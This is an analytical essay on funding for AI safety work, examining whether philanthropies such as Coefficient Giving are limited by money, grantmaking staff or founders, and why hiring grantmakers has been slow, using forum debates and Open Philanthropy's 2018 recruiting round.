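Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was a recommender for SFF in 2021, 2024 and 2025, so he saw applications to the same funder before and after the crash. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found an abundance in 2024. In 2025 he saw even more good ones, and many of the organisations were growing beyond what SFF could support.

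This is one man's judgement, and his standards may have changed along with his views on AI. Groups that might once have gone to the FTX founders' foundation also had to apply elsewhere after 2022, so an increase in good applications at SFF could reflect less funding elsewhere rather than more projects. The further increase between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain that way, since FTX had been gone for more than a year before the earlier round. Todd's conversations also point to real growth. The people he spoke to described a large rise in the number of people working on AI safety, partly because existing organisations had moved into the field and partly because the subject's new prominence had attracted newcomers.

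SFF's grants grew in 2026 once it had a second donor, which also fits this account. But the recommenders' time was scarce too. In 2024 and 2025, Zvi worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. SFF kept making grants by accepting less scrutiny of each one.

### Asset prices and the supply of projects

Changes in asset prices explain much of the shift in judgement between 2020 and 2023. Rising prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies made donors much richer, and Todd saw a growing surplus of money relative to talent. The FTX fortune then vanished, and funders began to describe a shortage of money. The number of capable people did not change comparably over the same period.

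Todd's own calculation shows that prices cannot be the whole explanation. Removing the $18 billion attributed to FTX would leave $32 billion in his example and an overhang of $415 million a year, more than three times the 2015 figure. Even the roughly $20 billion that he attributed to Open Philanthropy alone in 2024 would yield $400 million a year, against a wage bill of $225 million for the people counted in 2021. The resulting overhang of $175 million is still larger than when he first warned of a talent gap. Eliminating it would require an increase of almost 80 percent in either the number of funded people or the cost of each person. Growth in AI safety may have closed some of this gap. Part of the difference is also that grant seekers can spend only what a donor's staff approve, not the donor's whole wealth.

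The earlier changes had little to do with markets. Animal welfare went from lacking money to lacking people because one large donor arrived. Open Philanthropy's giving rose at least about sevenfold by 2017 as it built up its programmes, then stayed level for several years while Moskovitz's fortune continued to grow. Mowshowitz saw more worthy applications after 2021 as the field attracted more people and its organisations expanded, at a time when donors had less to give.

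## Why do funders report a staff shortage while good organisations still lack money?

By the spring of 2026 the complaint had reversed again. On 13 May Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. He said most of this money was held up because very few people could find, check and create things to fund. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year.

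Four days later a reader asked how funders could be short of staff while good organisations were still short of money. Several explanations fit both facts, and hiring more grantmakers would help under only some of them.

### What funders said in 2026

In a hiring round that opened earlier that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) sought at least ten grantmakers and generalists for five teams, which expected to give about $1 billion that year for work on AI and biological catastrophes. It told applicants, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding," and said it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. In September it still named staff time as its main limit, but it now especially wanted experienced people who could set strategy and build new programmes. Such people are much rarer than capable graduates, so the shortage may be specifically of them rather than of staff in general.

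Julian Hazell left Coefficient's AI governance team early in 2026 after two and a half years. That spring, he said the team had regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar, or left them waiting too long, mostly because it lacked the staff to assess them. He said promising ideas for new projects also went unexplored. Some of the proposals might have proved weak if investigated, and Hazell did not estimate how many would have passed.

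In one case reported by 80,000 Hours, two researchers were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation, and both had other job offers. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, thought the grant to them would probably not have happened if her team had been slower or smaller.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who were recruiting. Muehlhauser's post and both of Coefficient's statements encourage readers to apply for jobs. Hazell had left, but he was about to join Astralis, another funder that needs grantmakers, and was urging readers to consider grantmaking. 80,000 Hours repeats the claim and says that other, unnamed major funders have told it the same, but Coefficient is its main funder, so the repetition adds little independent support. Still, recruiters have easier ways to attract applicants than admitting that they cannot spend their donor's money, which a donor might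 well regard as a failure.

Three other large funders, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the OpenAI Foundation, do not appear to have said publicly that staff time limits their giving. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), a notice for one to three posts with a deadline of 11 June, describes the organisation as rapidly scaling its grantmaking. Its *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* (2026) reports that Longview directed more than $70 million in 2025 and aims to direct about $200 million in 2026. This hiring does not show that a staff shortage has held Longview back, because a funder that plans to nearly triple its giving will hire either way.

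The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to reporting a staff shortage. Its notice for more than 20 roles describes substantial resources and a team that is still small (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). One of the roles is a head of grant operations, who would build the systems for giving on a new scale. As of mid-2026, the foundation had not named an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026) puts its 2024 grants at only $7.6 million. Yet the foundation says it is well on its way to its goal of investing at least $1 billion within a year, so the missing staff have not obviously slowed it down.

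Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) until it closed, disputed the idea that a staff shortage was the main constraint. He wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that "evaluator hours" were not the largest obstacle to giving away billions of dollars well. He put more weight on the field's ability to notice important things that others underrate and act on them. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that judgement.

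Parikh had no posts to fill, so he had less at stake than the others, although he was going to advise the LTFF's successor. His view is closer to Coefficient's than it first appears. He accepted that small grants need dedicated staff, and he and his colleagues were leaving partly because they had more valuable things to do with their time. He agreed that people with good judgement are scarce, but did not think adding evaluators would supply what was missing.

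### Five organisations that could use $10 million

The reader who challenged Muehlhauser was the blogger Scott Alexander. In a comment on 17 May, he named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million and do more good than harm, even on Coefficient's own view of the world. Palisade and Apollo study dangerous behaviour in AI models, METR measures what the models can do, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Together they could absorb $50 million, more than the $30 million Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move in a first year. Alexander said he had not thought the list through and meant it only as a proof of concept.

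He also asked about SFF, where he has sometimes been a part-time recommender. Recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and all these organisations still lacked money. Forum readers gave his comment a higher score than the post.

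Muehlhauser replied the next day. He would not discuss particular organisations, but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks is doing well might still have a funding gap. His reasons concern different parts of the three-limit model of money, staff and projects.

| Muehlhauser's reason | What is short | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient help? |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants a wider mix of donors, and other money is scarcer than Coefficient's | Other donors' money | Only by bringing in other donors |
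| The group could use more money well, but not well enough to clear the bar | Projects above the bar that Coefficient has chosen | No |
| The group can now use more money, but it had a grant recently and nobody has looked again | Staff time | Yes |
| The group is waiting for a renewal or an expansion | Staff time | Yes, if the new person works on renewals |

He added that Alexander might be out of date in some cases, because Coefficient had just approved a large grant that few people knew about. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that almost all of the five groups had received money from Coefficient, most of them within the previous year. This fits the third reason, but it fits the second equally well, because Coefficient may have given each group what it thought worthwhile and then stopped.

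The two reasons that point to staff time depend partly on how Coefficient uses its staff. In the same reply, Muehlhauser said that probably most of the time his team gained from the hiring round would go into strategy and creating new projects, not existing grantees. The new hires would therefore shorten the queue less than the argument about idle money implies. If a large renewal were far above the bar and took a week to approve, it would be odd to leave it waiting while colleagues spent months searching for a founder. Either the renewals in the queue are worth less than they look from outside, or investigating them takes longer than Alexander assumed.

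Longer and larger grants would also reduce how often funders have to review the same organisation, because a well-funded group has less reason to request more money every few months. Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory working on controlling AI systems.

To illustrate Muehlhauser's first reason, suppose a policy group needs $10 million and will take no more than half of its budget from Coefficient, so that others regard it as independent. If it raises $3 million elsewhere, it can accept only $3 million from Coefficient and will still be $4 million short. Doubling Coefficient's staff would not change this, but each extra dollar raised elsewhere would add two dollars to the budget, because the group could then accept another dollar from Coefficient.

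Some groups want this kind of independence. Longview's public fund considered whether a project would benefit from diverse funding, according to the criteria reproduced by Granted AI, a directory of grants. Policy groups sometimes cited the fund's more than 2,000 donors to show that they did not depend on major funders or the industry. This helps explain why Longview also asked the public for donations. But everything the fund raised in 2025 would cover less than a sixth of one $10 million gap. SFF is a larger alternative, though it too now relies heavily on Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's chief donor.

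A shortage of grantmakers may still be causing the shortage of other donors. Muehlhauser says Coefficient advises dozens of other funders, some of whom have billions to give. Hazell thought such people would give more readily if there were more skilled grantmakers to find and vet projects for them. However, SFF grew after Moskovitz joined it, which suggests that money was the limit there.

Muehlhauser responded to Alexander's puzzle about SFF by saying that he did not know many of its latest grantees, that Coefficient already funded many of the others, and that in some cases he had private information that made him pessimistic. His answer allows for a possibility that Alexander left out: quick judgements can do good on average even if they miss facts that a longer investigation would reveal, and a useful grant can still fall below Coefficient's bar.

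Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would help SFF's recommenders a lot, because a group waiting in Coefficient's queue might need only a small grant to last until its renewal, while a group below Coefficient's bar would need a donor with a different bar. The totals in each category would also settle much of the public argument, since Muehlhauser did not indicate in his reply whether staff time explains most of the gaps or very few.

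### The bar, and what idle money is worth

Alexander and Muehlhauser applied different tests. Alexander asked whether more money would do more good than harm, while Muehlhauser asked whether it would meet Coefficient's much higher standard. When a group passes only the first test, Coefficient prefers to keep the money.

Outsiders cannot easily check how high funders' bar for grants is. Coefficient's target of a 2,000-fold return comes from its work on global health and wellbeing. 80,000 Hours notes that Coefficient does not use this target for AI safety, and only infers that Coefficient would not make AI grants it thought were substantially worse.

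The usual reason for a bar is that saved money can do good later, which also reduces the loss from not having a grantmaker. As an invented example, suppose a new hire would make $30 million in grants, each doing 1.5 units of good per dollar, for a total of 45 million units. Without the hire, Coefficient keeps the $30 million, so the loss is 45 million units minus the good the saved money eventually does. A sensible funder will also set its bar at the good a saved dollar would do, since it should fund anything that does more good than saving.

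| Good that a saved dollar does later | Sensible bar | Loss from the missing hire | Does a group offering 0.8 per dollar qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 million units | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 million units | Yes |
| 0 | Anything above 0 | 45 million units | Yes |

Muehlhauser's warning about idle millions is most serious in the lower rows, where money loses much of its value if spent late, as it could if powerful AI arrives first. But in those rows Coefficient should also be willing to fund more groups like those Alexander listed. If those groups could take the whole $30 million with almost no investigation and produce 0.8 units per dollar, the loss from the missing hire would fall to 21 million units in either row. Coefficient therefore cannot easily maintain both that delay makes its money nearly worthless and that its bar rules out more funding for organisations it admires.

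One possible reply is that a grant can do harm. One commenter cited Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI, which they considered a bad mistake in hindsight. An organisation may also get worse if it receives more money than it can manage, and even an easy grant takes some time to approve. These points support having a funding bar above zero, but they do not show that the present bar is right. The risks of doing harm and of overfunding an organisation also have nothing to do with how many grantmakers Coefficient employs.

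A commenter called Buhl asked about a different bar, which is how much evidence a grantmaker must collect before approving a grant. To Buhl, Coefficient seemed from outside to be short of staff because it expected grantmakers to form their own detailed views on each grant. Buhl asked why it didn't require less detail instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied on 29 June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Less rigorous investigations ease a staff shortage but lead to more mistakes.

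Coefficient Giving said in September that it would keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If money is plentiful, it is presumably rationing staff attention, but a high bar for funding would produce the same refusals. Hiring more grantmakers could change the outcome if Coefficient is rejecting most projects before anyone has looked at them properly, as Hazell described. It would not change refusals made after a full investigation, which reflect the bar.

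### Limits that come from donors and the law

A grantmaker may also be unable to use the donor's money for a project that is clearly good enough. 80,000 Hours warns prospective grantmakers that funders may override their decisions or forbid some of their favourite grants. It notes that Good Ventures stopped funding some areas within Coefficient's causes when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. An organisation in one of those areas could have a strong record and a grantmaker who knows it well, and still get nothing from Good Ventures. More grantmaking staff would not help it unless they brought in another donor.

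Jay K, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, listed subtler limits. A donor may object to a grantee's overheads, or a grant may fall outside the funder's remit or put its reputation at risk. Donors can also give on the condition that others do. Jaan Tallinn's $10 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons was conditional on another $10 million from other funders, according to *Lightcone Commons*. If those funders had given only $5 million, Tallinn's money could have stayed unspent even if there were enough evaluators.

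The law also limits what funders can support. In September, Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that billionaires were by then covering most of the obvious things in AI safety. He made an exception for partisan organisations and especially political candidates, who cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. He said this in passing, in a list of ways to help, but it differs from his comment in May, which concerned ordinary nonprofits that Coefficient could fund. Some of the gaps he saw in May may have closed as Coefficient sped up, but hiring more grantmakers would not close the gaps he described in September.

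Legal limits can also look like a staff shortage from inside a fund. Parikh wrote that many of the LTFF grants he most wanted to make were legally awkward, taking disproportionate time and exposing the LTFF's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, to disproportionate risk. Over time he found himself avoiding grants that would cause the charity trouble. A fund in this position completes fewer grants per person, and its managers feel overworked, but it may need a different legal structure rather than another grantmaker.

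Such overhead is proportionally highest for small grants. Jay K thought legal risk and administrative work grow roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether someone runs a pilot at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. It also says its new fund, which started with about $1 million, could use several times more. EA Funds was seeking donations, so it had a reason to say this. Still, small projects can lack money while Coefficient lacks staff, because Coefficient would have to make dozens of $25,000 grants to give out as much as it does in one ordinary grant.

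One could test whether restrictions are the problem by offering projects that one funder could not support to another with fewer restrictions. Lightcone Commons comes close to this. It accepts individuals, companies, foreign groups and American nonprofits that lobby, and it imported almost all of the LTFF's applications where it had permission. If its evaluators quickly fund many projects that had been stuck at the LTFF, legal structure was probably a large part of the obstacle. The evidence would be weaker if the Commons also applied a lower standard.

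### Waiting on purpose

Donors can also leave money unspent because they expect to do more good with it later. Coefficient Giving kept its giving level after 2017, which makes this explanation plausible. But its stated policy in 2026 is the opposite. It says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

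Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors, although it is unsure how much they will give or when. This is another reason to spend now. Once those donors are funding the same projects, a dollar Coefficient has saved will probably do less good than it would today.

Good Ventures' giving to global health suggests that it acts on the policy. EA Funds quotes Coefficient's announcement that it would give $1 billion in 2026 to the programmes that GiveWell recommends, up from the $175 million it had committed the previous December. Coefficient called this a one-off surge and attributed it mainly to the growth it expected in future giving. A donor committed to waiting would be unlikely to add $825 million in a single year. The increase also shows that this money can move quickly when another organisation has already evaluated the programmes.

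A funder that is waiting on purpose will normally set a budget and spend all of it. More staff might help it choose better grants, but it would still give the same total. A funder that lacks staff will give less than its donor would have allowed. Coefficient's published figures do not show such a shortfall. In the spring it expected to give about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September it was on track to commit more than that to its work on technical AI safety, security and training alone.

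This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who made the spring forecast knew how few staff they had and may already have allowed for the shortage. Coefficient also simplified its process later that year. It would be better to compare against the amount Good Ventures was willing to give if its grantmakers had found enough projects above the bar, but Coefficient does not appear to have published that figure.

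### Too few founders

Coefficient said in its hiring notice that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. A few weeks later, Muehlhauser wrote that many critical gaps remained for which his team had received no good applications, such as the need for an organisation that would publish credible scorecards of AI companies. Both statements can be true, since there may be too many applications for some kinds of work and no good ones for others. But the second describes a shortage of projects, not staff. Either shortage would leave money unspent, so a donor who saw only the bank balance would have trouble telling them apart.

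The best evidence for a shortage of founders is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September on the day that Coefficient named staff time as the main limit on its own impact. In launching the project, Coefficient said that for the field as a whole, "top talent is the bottleneck to progress", because the field needs institutions and institutions need founders. It responded with a bounty for people who refer successful founders, a programme of talent scouts, pitch days and more direct outreach.

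Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says founders can ask for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch. Coefficient will consider $200 million or more for an exceptional team or an organisation with a strong record. It will pay competitive salaries and may fund people who have not yet set up a legal entity. A funder that mainly lacked time to read good proposals would have little reason to pay strangers for bringing in more, so Coefficient evidently believes that it will not receive some of the best projects unless it seeks them out.

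Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Like the quick grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, this suggests that Coefficient can find the staff time when someone with a strong reputation wants to start something. These are selected successes, though, and the grantmakers who handled them may have left less famous applicants waiting.

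Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce, but he argues in a footnote that more grantmakers would help because they could spend more time looking for them. He says much of his team's success so far has come from people outside its usual networks. A Coefficient grantmaker in the same discussion described a colleague working closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing security problems, some of which became new programmes at Heron. On this view, grantmakers help find and create projects, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is scarce.

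Marcus Abramovitch doubted that this justified more hiring. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 made grants to them full time, or one grantmaker for every 28 workers. If a typical organisation had around ten people, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, which did not seem like many. The Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and the ratio uninformative, because it leaves out people who would join the field if funded. The grantmaker added that Coefficient felt more constrained by evaluating or creating opportunities than by directing money to them. Abramovitch answered that if money is plentiful but projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should stop making grants and run projects themselves.

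In July Aaron Scher reached a similar point by comparing four situations, with money and strong applicants each plentiful or scarce. He thought the field was closest to having plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends mostly on whether active grantmaking works. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard, because building a field usually is, and he had not seen evidence to justify confidence in it. Hazell has said that many of Coefficient's most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe in public. That may be true, but it means outsiders see only the examples that funders choose to share.

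EA Funds offers another way to increase the number of founders. It agrees that good ones are hard to find, but thinks more people would try if doing so were less risky. Most would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, and a small, quick grant makes that choice easier. Taking applications from anyone may also turn up projects that no funder had thought to ask for. If EA Funds is right, part of the founder shortage comes from a shortage of small first grants, and Project Tailwind, which starts at $200,000, will not address all of it.

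The clearest test would be to change how much effort goes into finding founders. If Coefficient assigned twice as many people to the search and launched about twice as many organisations of the same quality, staff time would have been the limit. If the extra people kept meeting the same candidates, or the new organisations were much worse, there would be too few founders for hiring to help much. Tailwind could provide some of this evidence if Coefficient reported how many submissions its staff considered worth funding and how long those waited for money. Many good proposals still waiting after months would suggest a lack of staff, while a small number that were all funded quickly would suggest a lack of founders. The number of unanswered applicants would be weaker evidence, since Coefficient has warned that it does not expect to respond to every submission and may close the call if too many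 arrive.

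## Why is hiring grantmakers slow?

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline of its hiring round by a week because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser wrote at the time that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned, and that there is often nobody else to hire when a strong candidate turns down an offer. Yet Coefficient also rejects many able people. Hazell, who did a lot of hiring there before he left, called the rounds very competitive and said that Coefficient had little trouble getting bright young people to apply.

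Both accounts can be true if most applicants lack something the funder needs, or if the funder cannot tell which applicants have it. The funder may also have too few experienced staff to train people who would eventually do well. The fullest evidence comes from 2018, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy.

### The 2018 recruiting round

*Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes a recruiting round that Open Philanthropy opened in February 2018 and finished hiring for by December. Muehlhauser managed the round, which Open Philanthropy called a full-year effort. Not all of the new analysts were going to be grantmakers. Open Philanthropy expected most of them to try both investigating grants and researching which causes to fund, and it wanted some to evaluate its past grants.

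Open Philanthropy put applicants through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, then invited those who did best to a three-month in-person trial. It paid people for the tests and gave trialists a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if they got no offer. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants explicitly withdrew, so the demands seem to have driven away few of those who started. That figure doesn't include people who saw the process described and never applied.

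Open Philanthropy invited seventeen people to a trial, and twelve began in September. Nearly all of them worked on a large project estimating what its farm animal welfare programme had achieved, and each did at least one other project closer to their own interests. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve. It also hired one applicant without a trial because that person's work tests were outstanding.

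Twelve three-month trials produced four hires, or nine months of trial work per hire, before any severance. Muehlhauser does not say how many people applied or how much staff time the round took. One applicant who reached a late stage guessed that many hundreds had applied and that staff had spent about 500 hours grading the research tests and interviewing the last group of candidates (in a comment on the pseudonymous 2019 forum post *After one year of applying for EA jobs*). That is about a month's work for three people, not counting the trial. If each trialist needed three hours of a manager's time a week, the trial would have taken about 470 hours more.

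Open Philanthropy turned away at least 95 percent of the more than one hundred applicants who had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. Muehlhauser concluded that the supply of talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing people and putting them to work. He suspected that several of those it rejected could excel there later.

Assessing candidates was slow even when they were in the office. In most cases the hiring committee had no good idea who suited the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted it could tell in less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show trialists. They did not know what a good result looked like or how their managers would judge them, and they found the programme more stressful than the organisers had realised.

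Some of the earlier work tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over years and knew what a good answer looked like, but they were less relevant to Open Philanthropy's work. A new test that asked applicants to evaluate a potential grant was closer to the job, but Muehlhauser thought it may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas.

Imperfect tests lead a careful employer to reject good people. Suppose 100 applicants look strong on paper and 20 of them could do the job straight away. A test passes 80 percent of those 20 and 20 percent of the other 80, so 16 suitable and 16 unsuitable applicants pass. If the employer hired them all, half of its new staff would fail. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 13 suitable applicants and 3 unsuitable ones. The employer would then make few bad hires, but it would have rejected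 about 7 of the 20 suitable applicants.

The review also has figures on how the best candidates heard about the job.

| Group | People | Came through several sources in Open Philanthropy's networks | Might not have applied without its encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results on work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to a trial | 17 | At least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | At least 2 | 3 |

None of the top 58 came from cold outreach, though Open Philanthropy had written to university departments and tried hard to reach underrepresented groups. Perhaps the people best suited to the work were already in its networks. But if one of the tests favoured people who knew the right ideas, insiders would have done better than equally able outsiders. The last column is less ambiguous. Three of the five people hired might never have applied if Open Philanthropy had only advertised and waited.

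What Open Philanthropy learned from the trial slowed its hiring further in the short run. It decided not to run another trial on this scale soon, and planned instead to try out far fewer people each year, with a programme designed for each of them. It also began writing training materials, which Muehlhauser thought could take years to finish, and offered to introduce some of the strongest rejected candidates to other employers.

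### What the search cost applicants

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes an applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Over twelve months, the applicant made 20 applications connected with effective altruism and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or perhaps twice that including time spent finding vacancies and looking into visas. Only four of the 20 processes paid the applicant anything.

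Open Philanthropy's research analyst round took 22 of those hours and ended with a test that involved writing up conversation notes. An application to evaluate grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism ended after the first interview. Most of the other jobs were in research, operations or project management, and one application was for a grant. The account therefore describes the small job market around the funders better than it does grantmaking itself.

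Other applicants described their own experiences in the comments. One had spent 16 hours on the research analyst application before being turned down, and could afford a year of searching only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. The applicant who guessed at the staff hours had spent 18 to 22 hours on the same round and was paid $1,100 for the tests, which worked out to more than their freelance rate. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, rejected this applicant but suggested them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which offered them a job.

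Twenty rejections would also be less remarkable in some other professions. One commenter pointed out that scientists looking for their first permanent job often send dozens of applications over many months. People in effective altruism, however, had been hearing for years that the field urgently needed them.

The mismatch can reduce the number of future applicants. In 2026 Scott Alexander said he no longer urged suitable friends to answer such appeals, because thousands of very smart people apply and then learn that the organisation did not mean them. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post had asked a couple of people at Coefficient whether it was worth applying, and had heard nothing back. In a 2019 comment on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, Muehlhauser had tried to reassure people that applicants did not waste Open Philanthropy's time, since it could always reject a larger share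 at each stage. This answers the worry about staff time but doesn't address the time applicants spend.

### Later rounds

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) said that its catastrophic-risk teams "feel pinched". It opened another large hiring round for more than 20 new positions, with a deadline of 9 November. It kept accepting applications after that date but warned that earlier applicants might get priority. The organisation had nearly doubled its staff the year before and had added more than 30 people so far that year, so it was able to hire in general.

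In late 2025, Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants and wanted to hire three or four more. Jake Mendel, one of the three, was not at all sure that enough candidates would meet the standard. When Coefficient offered him his job a little over a year earlier, it told him that he was the only candidate left and that it would not make the offer to anyone else if he declined.

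The 2026 round sought at least ten people. Neither this round nor the one in 2023 appears to have public figures for applications or hires, so outsiders cannot check Muehlhauser's statement that rounds routinely fall short of their target, or tell whether Coefficient has become better at using its applicants since 2018.

### Knowing the subject and judging people

80,000 Hours notes that subject expertise helps a grantmaker judge a project much more than it helps them judge the people who would run it. A machine learning expert may be a poor judge of founders, and a good recruiter may be unable to tell an important research idea from a fashionable one.

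Subject knowledge can make a large difference to grantmaking. A colleague of Mendel's said the team would have made fewer and worse grants for theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) without Mendel, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. But Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them want to remain researchers. One critic of Coefficient sent it a list of about ten people he thought had the right technical understanding. Many were unwilling to give up their research or other work entirely.

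Other jobs at the same funder require less expertise. Coefficient Giving told applicants in 2026 that most of its openings did not need deep technical expertise. In 2023 Jason Schukraft, who led Open Philanthropy's research on which catastrophic risks to prioritise, was not looking for any particular background. He said most of his team had been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year before. His team did research rather than grantmaking, and he still expected applicants with some knowledge of the field to do better, but capable people can evidently learn enough about the subject within months to be useful.

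It is harder to test whether someone judges people well. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for candidates who have hired successful staff or introduced people who went on to work well together, but new graduates have seldom had the chance to do either. Its guide describes a situation, blended from real cases, in which a grant applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their subordinates. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. An employer can use a written test to see how a candidate reasons about such a case, but can't find out until later whether the candidate judged the applicant correctly.

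### Authority over money

Funders are also cautious because a new grantmaker soon influences how they spend millions of dollars. Hazell contrasted this with research, where an organisation can hire someone junior and review their work before sharing it. Grant recommendations are harder for a busy manager to review quickly, and mistakes have worse consequences. He thought this makes funders slower to hire and to give new staff full autonomy, and that their caution is reasonable.

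A new hire's recommendation is hard for a manager to check because it may depend on several private conversations about whether a founder keeps promises or how they treat their staff. The manager would have to repeat those conversations, which would use up much of the time that the new hire was supposed to save. Coefficient's move towards a single approval for a typical grant speeds up its giving, but it also places more trust in the investigator, which gives Coefficient another reason to hire carefully.

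Funders can't quickly correct a grantmaker's poor judgment because the results of grants take too long to appear. They can count how many graduates of a fellowship find jobs in the field, but a policy paper may have no visible effect for years, and nobody can observe the catastrophe it may have helped to prevent. Some grants also do harm. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

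Colleagues will eventually notice if a funder hires the wrong person, but nobody finds out if it rejects someone who would have found an excellent project. This probably makes funders more careful about hiring than they should be, though there is no public evidence of how often either mistake happens.

### Too few managers, and the dispute over seniority

Alexander asked Hazell why charities that needed grantmakers did not just hire from the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell answered that the main shortage was of relatively senior people who focused on AI safety and could manage others, set a programme's direction and build teams. He tentatively suggested six or more years of work experience. Without such people, a funder has trouble taking on "a bunch of eager young generalists". He speculated that experienced people may also be less willing to try an unusual kind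 of work.

When Muehlhauser appealed for applicants a few weeks later, Alexander quoted this answer to him. Alexander said that if grantmakers had to be senior, it was no surprise that they were hard to find, and the requirement should be in the advertisement. Muehlhauser replied that he did not fully agree with Hazell. Some roles, such as those for specialists in China or information security, did need several years' experience, but general grantmaking roles often suited people straight out of university. He named four people his team had hired early in their careers, including Hazell and Catherine Brewer, and said that all four had directed a great deal of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months.

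Another reader then pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a rule. A degree from a famous university may itself have helped, or the movement may have had more members at those universities, so more applicants from there already knew the field and the people in it. Either way, the hires are weak evidence that a typical bright graduate has a good chance.

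Hazell and Muehlhauser disagreed less than Alexander's summary implied. Hazell had called senior people the bottleneck, but he hadn't said that every grantmaker must be senior, and his own first full-time job in AI safety was at Coefficient. Muehlhauser accepted that his team can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more managers. On both accounts, a team whose managers are already busy may gain little from another good graduate, but hiring a good manager could let it take on several.

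A team that is short of staff also lacks the time to recruit. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team had this problem in 2022 and 2023. Of its previous grantmakers, one had moved on to direct work and another had gone full-time to a different programme. Ajeya Cotra took over in the autumn of 2022 and was soon working full-time on emergency grants to projects that had lost their FTX money. She began to hire only when that work eased in January 2023. Her first hiring round, which added one person, was private because a public round takes far more organising.

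### Invisible work and rival employers

Hazell thinks that people who know AI safety well underrate grantmaking, partly because they see so little of it. Researchers publish papers that others can read and praise, but grantmakers have nothing comparable to show for an excellent grant, and much of the analysis behind it is too sensitive to publish. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that a lot of the good work in the job earns little social credit.

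The secrecy also makes hiring harder for employers. Grantmakers have trouble building a portfolio, so funders cannot easily judge an experienced candidate's past decisions. Grantmaking skills may also be worth less to employers outside AI safety, which makes the job riskier for someone unsure of staying in the field. And funders often look for candidates among researchers, though a generalist who likes variety may suit the work better than a researcher who wants to spend six months on one question.

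AI companies want some of the same people. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls doing one of his early projects as a trial employee. According to an Open Philanthropy staff profile, he joined in September 2018, the month the trial programme began, so he was probably one of the twelve trialists. He went on to lead a research team and was not mainly a grantmaker, so his departure did not directly reduce Coefficient's capacity to make grants. But after about seven years, Coefficient lost one of the few people who had come through a very expensive search.

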